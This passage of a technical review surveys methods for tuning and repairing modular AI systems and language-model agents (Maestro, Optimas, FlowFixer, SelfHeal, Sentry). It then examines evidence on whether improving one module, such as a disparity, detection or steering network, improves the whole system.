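In an end-to-end design, no module can discard information that another needs, and engineers don't have to decide which module to repair. But repairing the system then means repairing a single network, with the same risk of regressions. Engineers also lose the intermediate outputs that would show whether the car detected a pedestrian, and the integration rules that a tool like ARIEL could edit. The design doesn't guarantee robustness either. Rambo, for example, makes errors under motion blur.

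Training through the connections also requires every part to respond smoothly to its input. A rule that brakes when the gap falls below 10 metres gives the same command at 15 metres as at 14.9, so its gradient is zero and can't be used to improve the detector. Database searches have a similar problem. A company that rents a language model over the internet usually receives only text and can't compute gradients through the model. Developers of such systems have to try changes, run the system and keep the ones that raise its score.

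### Tuning settings and structure

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2025), in *Maestro*, present a tool from their company, RELAI, that searches for two things at once. The graph G specifies which modules exist and how information flows between them. The configuration C contains their settings, such as prompts, choice of language model and available tools. Maestro tries to solve:

maximise E[μ(Y)] over G and C, subject to cost ≤ κ, Ω(G) ≤ τ and R ≤ B

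Here Y is the system's output and μ is its score. The cost is the average amount of money, time or text processed per run. Ω(G) measures how complicated the graph is, and R is the number of trial runs that the search uses. The limits κ, τ and B stop Maestro from choosing a system that uses far more resources to score slightly better.

Maestro alternates between two steps:

1. It keeps the graph fixed, tries new settings and keeps the best.
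2. It tries small edits to the graph, such as adding a module, removing one or reconnecting two. Each new graph gets a brief round of tuning before Maestro scores it.

The brief tuning helps in cases like the invented question-answering system, where a new format for the notes looks bad until the answer module's prompt matches it, but only if the short search finds that prompt. Maestro also uses written feedback, such as a comment that an interview skipped a question, to choose the next edit.

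The largest improvement was in a financial interviewer, an agent that had to question customers about five topics and base each question on earlier answers. A language model judged whether the agent had collected all the required information in each of 50 simulated test interviews. The original agent did so in one interview. Tuning its prompt and its choice of model raised this to 33, and changing the graph as well raised it to 46. The main addition was a variable that records which topics are finished, and this list is passed back to the model at every turn. Changing the prompt can't add this separate storage, though it can instruct the model to keep track of the topics.

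A second application was an assistant that answered questions about company finances. Maestro added tools for calculating averages, standard deviations and growth, which the language model had previously calculated itself. The average score rose by 41.3 points, compared with 19.7 when Maestro could only tune the settings.

The gains were smaller on two public benchmarks, HotpotQA and IFBench. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and IFBench measures how many of a user's detailed instructions an answer follows. The other methods in the comparison tune only prompts.

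| Benchmark | Best other method | Maestro, prompts only | Maestro, prompts and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.00% | 70.33% | 72.33% |
| IFBench | 55.95% | 56.12% | 59.18% |

On HotpotQA's 300 test questions, the full method answered ten more correctly than its best rival, and prompt tuning alone answered four more. The saving in trial runs is more impressive, since Maestro needed 240 runs to tune the HotpotQA prompts, while the rival method, GEPA, used more than 6,000. But on IFBench, the best rival reached its peak after about as many runs as Maestro.

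This evidence has several weaknesses. Wang and colleagues took the rivals' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods, and they keep Maestro's technical details secret, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Some of the gain may also come from extra computing, because the new graphs run more steps. On IFBench, for example, Maestro added a step that checks the answer and triggers another rewrite if it finds a problem. Finally, the experiments compare changing both structure and settings with changing settings alone, but don't test changing structure alone, so they show that structure matters but not that the two had to change together.

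### A local objective for each module

Maestro evaluates settings by running the whole system, which takes a long time if the system is slow or the search needs thousands of trials. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each module a local reward, a number that predicts how much the module's output will help the final result. The local reward gives a module in the middle of the system its own target, which a requirement on the whole system doesn't provide.

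Optimas learns and uses the local rewards as follows:

1. Run the system as far as a particular module and generate two possible outputs from it.
2. Run the rest of the system several times with each output and average the final scores. The output with the higher average is the better one.
3. Train a small language model to give the better output a higher local reward. All the modules share this model, but each has its own final layer.
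4. Pick a module at random and improve it by its local reward. Optimas compares candidate prompts, trains the weights of models it has access to by reinforcement learning, and samples other settings in favour of those with high rewards.
5. Test the whole system on a small set of examples and keep the change only if the final score rises. Then update the local rewards, since the change may have made them inaccurate.

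The training loss in the third step is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the local rewards of the better and worse outputs, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.31 if the better output gets a reward of 2 and the worse one gets 1, and it rises to 1.31 if those rewards are swapped.

Wu and colleagues built one system for each of five tasks. In the table, every score is out of 100 and higher is better.

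| Task | Before tuning | Best other optimiser | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a shopper's next product | 21.21 | 21.89 | 24.24 |
| Answering medical questions | 57.46 | 67.93 | 69.13 |
| Searching biomedical records | 40.73 | 41.40 | 50.54 |
| Answering questions from several documents | 33.80 | 44.90 | 50.48 |
| Writing code | 36.67 | 35.71 | 38.92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for the shopping and coding tasks they did not use the highest competing score. The average is about 10.6% if every task is compared with its highest competing score, counting the untuned system as a competitor. The shopping result is also uncertain because the untuned system's score had a standard deviation of 3.78 points, which is larger than the gain.

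Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. DSPy, which tunes prompts, raised the score for answering questions from several documents by 11 points but lowered the scores for shopping and coding by about 3 points each. So tuning towards the right goal can still make a system worse on new examples.

The local rewards were useful but far from perfect. Of two outputs from the same module, the one that led to a better final score received the higher local reward 78% of the time on average, and 65% of the time in the medical system. When the researchers gave GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, 20 examples and asked it to judge, it chose the better output 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. How good an intermediate output looks is evidently a poor guide to whether it helps the modules downstream.

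Optimas still changes one module at a time. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, it ends at a point where no change to a single module would improve the system. The system that scores 70% in the invented example is at such a point, so the proof doesn't rule out Optimas getting stuck there. Optimas gives the modules a shared goal, but it doesn't search for changes that work only in combination.

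### What stands in the way of joint tuning

Developers often don't own every module. If a system uses another company's language model, they can change the prompt or switch models, but they can't retrain the model to suit the rest of the system. In the two applications, Maestro could choose among three OpenAI models but had no access to their weights.

Modules also change on different schedules. Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) report in *SelfHeal* that in 2025 LangChain, the most popular library for building language-model agents, had more than 45 new versions, and LlamaIndex, the second most popular, had more than 60. Joint tuning fits the current versions of the modules to one another, so updating any of them can undo the fit. A team that updates its detector every month and its planner every year would have to test and perhaps retune both each month.

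The goals for different parts of a system can also conflict. For example, a change to a shared detector may help a traffic-light classifier but harm a road-sign classifier. Developers can combine the two goals in a weighted score, but they then have to decide how many misread signs count as much as one misread light. Accuracy also trades off against speed and cost, which is why Maestro sets limits on those two.

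A single score may also reward the wrong thing. In the Optimas system for questions from several documents, the local reward for one module favoured short outputs. The final measure, F1, explains why. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct words that the answer contains:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "It was founded in Paris" has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.33, although a reader would accept both. Part of the improvement may therefore come from shorter answers rather than better ones. Joint tuning makes this problem worse than tuning one module does, because every module adapts to the flaw in the measure.

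The number of full system runs needed can also be a serious obstacle. Optimas used the equivalent of about 710 runs per task, and LLMSelector, a method that chooses a language model for each module, used 2,800. This is practical for a system that answers questions in seconds, but much less so for one that has to drive a simulated car for several minutes in each run.

### Diagnosing and editing agent workflows

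A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching the web or running code, and to decide what to do with the results. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent System Operations* that when planning fails in a system of several agents, often no single agent is at fault. The plan may leave out a subtask, or two agents may each wait for the other. Improving one agent may not fix such failures, and the repair has to change how the agents work together.

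*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* presents a tool called FlowFixer for making such repairs. It works on Dify, Coze and n8n, platforms where users build a workflow by connecting ready-made nodes on a screen. A node may call a language model, search a database, run code or choose between two paths. FlowFixer repairs a failed workflow as follows:

1. Convert the record of the failed run into a standard list of nodes, with each node's type, settings, input and output.
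2. Ask a language model, GPT-5.2, to write formal conditions for each node. Some require an item to exist, some require one node to run before another, and others require the content to make sense, such as a travel plan that stays within budget.
3. Check the recorded outputs against the conditions. Nodes that break many conditions and come early in the workflow are the main suspects.
4. Choose one of 16 root causes, such as a poor prompt or a wrong connection, and look up the matching repair strategy.
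5. Write a patch using five kinds of edit: insert, remove, replace, append and swap.
6. Reject the patch without running it if it breaks the workflow's structure, doesn't suit the task, doesn't address the diagnosed cause, or changes far too much or too little.
7. Run the edited workflow on the original test inputs. If it fails, try another patch or repeat the diagnosis, up to a fixed number of attempts.

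In one case, a workflow for planning a summer trip to Iceland suggested unsuitable activities and left out hotels. The unsuitable activities appeared at the end of the workflow, but FlowFixer found the fault near the beginning, in the node that divided the job into smaller tasks. That node had dropped the season and created no task for hotels. FlowFixer rewrote its prompt to preserve the traveller's requirements.

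Another workflow answered questions but crashed when a user typed something very long or in the wrong format. FlowFixer's first patch added a node to check the input but left the next node connected directly to the start, so the check would have had no effect on that node. FlowFixer rejected this patch before running it, and its second patch placed the new node between the start and the next node. The repair worked only because FlowFixer added the node and changed a connection together.

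The experiments used 443 workflow failures, 307 from an existing collection and 136 new ones from n8n. FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of them. The next best method, ReCreate, which rewrites an agent based on its past successes and failures, repaired 59.4%. SWE-agent, a general tool for repairing software, repaired 43.7%. A repair counted as successful if the edited workflow passed the original test inputs, and the study reports no separate test for regressions.

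FlowFixer depends heavily on its record of earlier repairs, both from the current case and from past ones. Without this record, its success rate fell to 41.7%, below every competing method. When only the lessons from past cases were removed, the rate fell to 48.4%, so a new user with no history might see much weaker results. The rate was 47.0% when FlowFixer worked from the raw log of the run, without the standard list and formal conditions.

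Language-model and agent nodes made up 47% of the repaired nodes, code and templates made up another 20%, and the rest were nodes for searching, choosing paths and using outside tools. This spread is good evidence that a repair tool should be free to edit any part of a workflow. It is weaker evidence that several parts usually have to change together, because the figures don't include how many repairs changed more than one node.

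### Repairing an agent's code

Developers who write agents in code face a wider range of faults. Islam and colleagues studied 930 bugs from programming forums and public code, and sorted the fixes into 23 patterns. The most common fix on Stack Overflow was to add a missing operation, such as the step that converts documents into a searchable form. Only 5% to 7% of the fixes changed a prompt, so a tool that tunes only prompts would miss most of these bugs.

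Some bugs also appear to be in one module when they are in another. One agent could not answer "What's my name?" using the earlier conversation, which looked like a memory failure. But it answered "Do you know my name?" correctly. The memory was therefore working, and the model had interpreted the two questions differently, so replacing the memory module would not have helped.

To test automatic repair, Islam and colleagues built AgentDefect, a benchmark of 37 faulty agents that run without crashing but give the wrong output. Crashes were more than ten times as common in the Stack Overflow data, but they usually come with an error message that helps locate the fault. Each entry has the faulty code, a corrected version, a test and a sentence describing what the user wanted.

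Their repair tool, SelfHeal, uses two agents:

1. Before any repair, a language model summarises known bugs and their fixes, then writes a rule for each of the 23 patterns. The bugs in AgentDefect are left out of this step.
2. The fix agent reads the faulty code and the user's aim. It can look up the rules and search the web before it submits a new version.
3. The critic agent compares the two versions, checks online that the new code uses the libraries correctly, and makes sure that the test can run it. It then accepts the repair or gives reasons for rejecting it.
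4. After a rejection, the fix agent tries again. SelfHeal allows three versions and returns the last one even if the critic rejects it.

The table compares SelfHeal with simply asking the same language model to fix the code.

| Language model | Bugs fixed by a direct request | Bugs fixed by SelfHeal | SelfHeal's average cost | SelfHeal's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 of 37 | 20 of 37 | $0.05 | 42 seconds |
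| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 of 37 | 21 of 37 | $0.08 | 43 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 of 37 | 22 of 37 | $0.44 | 323 seconds |

SWE-agent fixed 14 bugs with GPT-5.2, six fewer than SelfHeal with the same model. SelfHeal's results with the three models differ by only one or two bugs, too few to justify paying nine times as much for Gemini. In further tests with Gemini, SelfHeal fixed 15 bugs without the rules, 17 without web searches and 19 without the critic. The rules seem to help most, probably because agent libraries change faster than a language model's training data.

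The results may look better than they would in practice because the critic can read the test that later decides whether the repair worked. Neither agent runs the test, but the critic can reject code that obviously won't pass it. A developer with a new bug may not have a test. The benchmark is also small, covers only two libraries and puts each agent in a single file. SelfHeal would need changes before it could repair a large system with many files.

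### Rescuing a run in progress

FlowFixer and SelfHeal change a system's workflow or code, and Maestro and Optimas change its settings or structure, so all four affect every later run. An agent in the middle of a task may need help sooner. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tries to rescue the current run without changing the agent. The August 2026 study mostly used small language models that can run on a local computer.

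Dubey wrote three simple checks that don't need a language model. The first recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the data the agent received. The second confirms that the agent used every tool the task required, and the third checks whether each tool's result has a form the tool can produce. The repair experiment used failures in the agent's final answer.

When a check fails, the system restores the conversation to the last step at which the agent gathered facts, adds a message naming the failed check and lets the agent continue. The message doesn't contain the right answer.

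In 120 runs, this raised the number of successes from 63 (52%) to 88 (73%). It fixed 25 of the 55 failed runs that the checks had caught and broke none of the correct ones, because the checks never flagged a correct run. It required about one extra call to the language model per run.

A language model can give a different answer when it retries a task, so some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt without any advice. Dubey measured this by rerunning from the same step without a message. This rescued 16% of the failures, compared with 45% when the message named the failed check. At that rate, rerunning alone would have raised the overall success rate to about 60%, so luck on the second attempt could explain roughly a third of the improvement.

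More detailed messages did not work better. A general instruction to check the work rescued 36% of the failures, and so did a message detailing the error, even though 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total. Telling the agent to use its calculator rescued 28%. Of the five kinds of help Dubey tested against resampling, only naming the failed check remained clearly better after correction for multiple comparisons.

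The experiment probably reused the runs that Dubey had studied when writing the checks. That set contained 63 correct runs, which matches the starting success rate, while a later test set contained 64. The reuse may not have affected detection much, since the checks caught 96% of failures in the first set and 93% in the later one, with no false alarms in either. The tasks are a greater limitation, because a program can easily recalculate a total but can't check the quality of a report or a travel plan in the same way.

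Rerunning an agent also can't repair a lasting fault in the system. In a separate test, Dubey caused five kinds of failure, five times each. Rerunning fixed only one kind, in which the agent had drifted from its goal, and only in four of the five runs. When a tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again. The system could stop a looping agent after 10 steps instead of 30, but someone still had to repair the tool.

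### Learning from earlier rescues

Dubey's method starts afresh with every run, so an agent that repeats a mistake in a later run will need the same correction again. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of what worked. It monitors an agent's last five cycles of reasoning, action and result. If the agent tries an invalid action, Sentry prompts it for a valid one. If the agent is stuck or its reasoning doesn't fit what it has observed, Sentry identifies the problem, retrieves up to five lessons from similar failures and uses them to suggest a next step.

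Sentry then follows the agent for the next ten cycles and stores a new lesson only if the agent recovers. A language model without access to the final score judges whether the agent has recovered. People who reviewed a sample of cases agreed with these judgements 81.8% of the time.

Ji and colleagues tested Sentry with Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on four collections of tasks. The table compares Sentry with the best of four other systems that intervene during a run.

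| Tasks and measure | Agent alone | Best other system | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, average reward from 0 to 1 | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| Using everyday apps, checks passed | 25.59% | 27.56% | 38.53% |
| Fixing software, issues resolved | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Using websites, share of steps completed | 42.0% | 68.7% | 73.6% |

The team also made a comparison similar to Dubey's resampling test. At 200 points where Sentry was about to give advice, they continued the same run once with the advice and once without. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with advice and 33.5% without. The final score was better with advice in 74 cases, worse in 25 and the same in 101.

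Timing matters because advice that fixes one failure can cause another. A rival system, AgentGuard, warns an agent when a page hasn't changed. The warning helped an agent that was repeating a search. But in a later shopping task, the page stayed the same because the agent was correctly selecting options for a product. After the warning, the agent left the page and bought the product without the options.

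Showing an agent every lesson all the time can also lower its performance. When Ji and colleagues gave the agent all the lessons throughout each shopping task, its average reward fell from 0.364 to 0.296, even though Sentry still supplied the relevant ones after a failure. When they removed the step that checks whether an agent needs help, the reward fell to 0.136 in the main shopping test, lower than the agent scored on its own.

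Sentry's lessons also helped with new tasks. On 50 unseen shopping tasks, Sentry scored 0.251 with no stored lessons, 0.364 with lessons from 50 earlier tasks, and 0.495 when it could keep adding lessons as it worked. The improvement therefore lasts beyond a single run, but it is stored in Sentry, and the agent's prompts, code and model stay the same. If a developer removes Sentry or loses its lessons, the old failures can return. Sentry also makes the language models process 54% more text for as long as the system is in use.

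## Whether a better module makes a better system

Repairing one network at a time makes the most sense if improving a module also improves the whole system. Developers could then repair each network using its own test, without changing the others. Otherwise, a repair may leave the system no better or even make it worse, so developers have to measure every repair on the whole system.

Some research assumes that gains carry over. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) compares an AI system to a computer, where a better processor or memory often improves overall performance. For the sake of analysis, it treats the system's performance p as a function of the performance of its L modules:

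p = h(p₁, p₂, …, p_L)

It assumes that h rises when any module's score rises, and that a better model in one module never harms another module. These assumptions let a developer judge each module separately. With five modules and ten candidate models for each, the developer then compares 50 options instead of 10⁵ = 100,000 possible systems.

### Self-defeating improvements

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that the assumption can be false. They define a self-defeating improvement as follows. A developer replaces an upstream model v with a new version v′ that does better on v's own test. At least one downstream model w then does worse on its test, even after the developer retrains it on the output of v′. If ℓ is the error on a test and w′ is the retrained downstream model:

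ℓ_v(v′) < ℓ_v(v), but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w)

The definition requires retraining. Retraining would help a controller that had merely adapted to a faulty detector, but a self-defeating improvement still makes the system worse after retraining.

Ordinary software modules largely avoid this problem because each has a specification of what it should do, and other modules rely only on that. A trained network has no such specification. Downstream models learn to use whatever it outputs, including its systematic errors, so a change to one model can affect all the others.

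### Where the extra error comes from

To explain how a self-defeating improvement can happen, Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Let w\* be the best possible downstream model, w† the best conceivable model that works from v's output, and w†_H the best model of the type the developer has chosen, such as a linear classifier. The trained model is w, and w∘v means that w works from the output of v. Averaged over the data:

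ℓ(w∘v) − ℓ(w\*) = [ℓ(w†∘v) − ℓ(w\*)] + [ℓ(w†_H∘v) − ℓ(w†∘v)] + [ℓ(w∘v) − ℓ(w†_H∘v)]

The terms on the right are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. The table gives invented error rates for a system before and after an upgrade to v.

| Downstream model | With the old v | With the new v |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 5% | 5% |
| Best conceivable from v's output | 8% | 6% |
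| Best of the chosen type | 12% | 14% |
| Actually trained | 15% | 17% |

Replacing the old v with the new one changes the three errors from 3, 4 and 3 percentage points to 1, 8 and 3. The new v's output contains more useful information, but the chosen type of downstream model can't use it, so the system gets worse.

Upstream error rises when the new output has lost information the downstream model needs. Suppose v learns to tell cats from dogs, and a downstream model uses v's internal description of each picture to identify the breed of dog. A new v might separate cats from dogs better by giving all dogs nearly the same description, which would leave the breed classifier little information for telling breeds apart.

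Approximation error rises when the downstream model is too simple for the new output. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the upstream model v places each example at a point on a plane, and the downstream model w separates two classes with a straight line. The new v places the points more accurately, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so a straight line separates them less well than before.

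Estimation error rises when the downstream model could use the new output but has too little training data to learn how. In another illustration, w can draw curved boundaries but has only six training examples. After the upgrade, the best boundary is more complex, and six examples are no longer enough to find it.

### When two modules feed a third

A system can also fail when two upstream models that feed the same downstream model are poorly matched, because the best version of one depends on what the other provides. Wu and colleagues call the resulting loss the upstream compatibility error, which is part of the upstream error.

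In an invented example, cases 1 to 5 are positive and cases 6 to 10 are negative. Model v is wrong on cases 4 and 5, so its accuracy is 80%. Model u is wrong on cases 1, 2, 3 and 6, so its accuracy is 60%. The downstream model receives only their answers and gives the best answer it can for each combination.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
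| Correct answer | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| Model v | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| Model u | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| System with u and v | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| System with v and a copy of v | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |

The downstream model receives the same inputs in cases 4, 5 and 6, because u outputs "positive" and v outputs "negative" in all three. Two of the three cases are positive, so the best answer is "positive", which is wrong only for case 6. The system therefore gets nine cases right, more than u or v alone.

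If a developer replaces u with a copy of v, that module's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the downstream model receives the same input for cases 4 to 10. Five of these seven cases are negative, so its best answer for all of them is "negative", and the system gets only eight cases right. Retraining the downstream model cannot help, because it already gives the best answer for each input it receives.

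A smaller improvement to u would have helped the system more. If the developer had corrected only u's mistake on case 6, u's accuracy would have risen to 70%, but the system would have got all ten cases right. The system's accuracy here depends on whether the modules make the same mistakes, which their separate accuracy scores don't measure.

This can happen in real products when the models' tasks are related. Wu and colleagues give the example of one model that predicts whether a person will click on an advertisement and another that predicts whether they will buy the product. Nobody can buy through the advertisement without clicking on it, so the two models' predictions may well be correlated.

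Shared mistakes can also help, depending on how a system combines its modules. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses systems that combine several predictions into one training label. If the combining rule is sound, the label can be wrong only when at least one prediction is wrong. With ten predictions that are each wrong 2% of the time, up to 20% of labels can be wrong if the mistakes never coincide, but at most 2% if they always do. More accurate predictions can't remove errors caused by the combining rule.

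### Detecting cars and pedestrians with two cameras

Wu and colleagues then looked for self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that finds cars and pedestrians using two cameras side by side. A network estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the two pictures. Ordinary code converts disparity d into depth with the formula C/d, where C depends on the cameras, and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Separate detectors for cars and pedestrians then use the cloud and the pictures.

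The team trained the original disparity network to minimise errors in depth and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The difference matters because depth is a constant, C, divided by disparity, so a small error in disparity causes a large error in depth when an object is far away. If C is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. An estimate that is one pixel too low puts the near point at 400/39 = 10.3 metres and the far point at 400/9 = 44.4 metres.

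The new network reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. Wu and colleagues trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each network. The table gives their average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. The last column gives the scores the detectors could achieve with the true disparities.

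| Detector and task | Original network | New network | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors became about one point worse. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to errors from the new upstream network, which was less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were. A drop this small might change with another training run, but both detectors also lost about a point when the team scored them on a view from above.

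The car result shows, in part, why developers need to choose the right test. The new network estimated disparity better, but a developer who had measured depth errors might have kept the old one.

The pedestrian result is harder to explain this way. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, and the new network was more accurate at that range. Yet Point-RCNN's score fell by almost seven points. Frustum PointNet's score fell by about two points in the view from above and hardly changed in three dimensions. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detectors had been harmed by training on distant pedestrians, whose point clouds were probably noisier with the new network.

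They tested this by training the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres. After this change, the new disparity network improved Point-RCNN from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet from 44.10 to 46.14. The new network had already been providing better information, but the detectors could use it only after their own training data changed. This supports the view that developers sometimes have to change dependent modules together.

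The restricted training produced a more useful repair for Frustum PointNet than for Point-RCNN. Frustum PointNet gained about three points over its original score of 43.02, while Point-RCNN's new score of 34.20 is still slightly below the 34.42 it achieved with the original network and all the pedestrians.

Upstream improvements can also help a great deal. Judging by their scores with true disparities, all four detectors would gain between 19 and 28 points if the disparity network made no mistakes. Wu and colleagues write that improving a model often improves the models downstream. But their experiment shows that improving the current network without perfecting it can make the system worse.

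### From better detection to better driving

The stereo experiment measured how well the system detected objects, but included no driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put each of 16 detectors into the same self-driving system and tested it on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The detectors, which find other road users in laser scans, were of eight designs, each at two stages of training.

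Cars generally drove better with detectors that scored higher on detection tests. Average precision had a correlation of 0.805 with the driving score, which combines how much of the route the car completed with how well it avoided collisions and traffic violations. Its correlation with the number of collisions was 0.903 in absolute value. The nuScenes Detection Score, another standard measure, had slightly stronger correlations with both, at 0.852 and 0.907.

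This is good evidence that gains can carry over, but not that every gain will. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.805 would mean that in about one comparison in five, the car drove worse with the detector that had the higher average precision. The study also included half-trained detectors, so its detectors probably differed more than a network and its repaired version would. Schreier and colleagues recommend such measures for rough comparisons and warn that a different planner might give different results.

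Giving more weight to important mistakes might help a test predict some aspects of driving but not others. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. Its correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighted measure gave higher scores to cautious cars, which completed less of their routes.

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) instead scores a detector by how much its mistakes affect the driving plan. When this measure and standard ones gave different results, people agreed with this one 79% of the time. Schreier and colleagues tested two simpler measures of the same kind, which compare the planned path with the one the planner would choose if given the true position of every object. Both predicted collisions less well than average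 precision did. Schreier and colleagues didn't test Philion's measure, and its agreement with people's judgements of which mistakes matter doesn't show how well it predicts driving performance.

The local rewards in Optimas, the tuning method by a different Wu and colleagues, also predict a module's effect on the whole system, but imperfectly.

### Mistakes that other modules absorb

A detector can also become much worse without visibly changing how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied printed patterns that stop a detector from recognising a stop sign. Earlier researchers had measured how often these patterns fooled the detector, but not whether the car drove past the sign without stopping.

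Wang and colleagues measured how often four detectors missed real signs with the patterns on them, then reproduced those rates in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The attacks succeeded about 45% of the time on average, and the most effective one 71%. Yet the car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The tracker prevented the violations. It keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames, so occasional detections are enough to keep the sign there. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack, the detector still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres, so the car was tracking the sign in time to stop.

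In these runs, making the detector robust to the patterns would have greatly improved its own score without changing how often the car stopped. But this result depends on the rest of the system. In a further test of one attack at 35 miles per hour, the detector made the same mistakes at the same rates in every setup. A gently braking car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. With harder braking, it always stopped.

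The type of object also mattered. A patterned T-shirt that hid pedestrians from the detectors led to collisions in about 47% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed. Wang and colleagues also designed attacks that took the whole driving system into account, and these often made the car run the stop sign. The tracker therefore does not always protect the car, and a detector repair that makes no difference in one situation may prevent a crash in another.

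### Testing a steering network alone and in a car

Even a system with only one network can behave differently from what a test of the network alone suggests, because the system's actions change its later inputs. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared tests of the network alone (offline) with tests of the whole system (online) for three networks that steer a car using camera images. The study extends their conference paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

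To test the network alone, they measured its average steering error on a prepared sequence of images and counted 2.5° or more as a failure. To test the whole car, they let the network steer in a simulator and counted a departure of about one metre or more from the centre of the lane as a failure. They used 90 scenarios with different roads, traffic and weather.

| Network | Scenarios in which the car failed | Failures that the network's own test missed |
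|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios, respectively. In almost all of these disagreements, the car failed but the network's own test had not found a failure. When the network's own test did find a failure, the car also failed in 74 of 76 cases, and in the other two it came close to the limit on a short road.

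Ul Haq and colleagues explain that small errors accumulate as the car drives. At 30 kilometres per hour, a car heading 1° off course drifts a metre to the side in about seven seconds. In one scenario, the network's steering error was always below 1° when it was tested on its own, but the car still strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

They also looked for conditions, such as particular types of road or weather, under which the test that needs fewer resources would be enough. None of the rules they found predicted agreement between the tests with more than 71% accuracy, and the rules differed from one network to another.

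In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) dispute the finding that model-level and system-level tests often disagree. They argue that averaging the error over a whole drive can hide a serious mistake. If a network is off by 1° for 57 seconds and by 15° for the last three, its average error is only 1.7°, which would pass the test. They also point out that the steering angles treated as correct came from an autopilot that may have taken a different path and so responded to different views.

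Stocco and colleagues therefore looked only at the three seconds before the car left the road. They compared the network's steering with a human driver's in the most similar training image. They tested Autumn and Chauffeur in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car, with 18 failing and 18 successful drives for each combination.

The two tests now agreed on 94% of Autumn's simulated drives and 100% of Chauffeur's. On the physical car, they agreed on 83% of Autumn's drives and 86% of Chauffeur's. When the team averaged the simulated errors over whole drives, as in the original study, the network's own test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. With the three-second window, it missed two of Autumn's failures and none of Chauffeur's.

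This is convincing evidence that the networks usually made large errors shortly before the car failed. It is weaker evidence that testing a network alone can predict failures, because Stocco and colleagues needed to know when the car left the road to choose which three seconds to examine. Also, all of their failing drives had disturbed images and none of their successful drives did. The experiment therefore left out disturbances that the car could handle, where testing the network alone might raise a false alarm.

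On the physical car, some of the test's false alarms came from differences in driving style. For example, the network sometimes began a turn slightly earlier than the human driver had, and the test counted this as a large error even though the car stayed on the road. Retraining the network to remove such errors would improve its score without making the car safer.

### Finding out when gains carry over

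The decomposition by Wu and colleagues suggests a way to find out why upgrading a module made a system worse. A developer can retrain the downstream model with more data, with more relevant data, or with a more flexible design. If one of these produces the expected improvement, the new module's output still contained the necessary information, but the downstream model had been unable to use it. If none does, the new output has probably lost something important, and the developer should change the upstream module or the test used to evaluate it. If the system has two upstream modules, the developer should also check whether the upgrade has made their mistakes more alike.

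Finding out how often a better module improves the whole system would take a larger experiment. Wu and colleagues retrained the downstream models but didn't test any driving, while Schreier and colleagues tested driving but kept the planner fixed. A stronger study would do both for many realistic upgrades, including repairs to a single network, in several systems. It would repeat the training to separate real effects from chance, and it would vary the downstream modules, since a tracker setting alone can determine whether a detector's mistakes matter.

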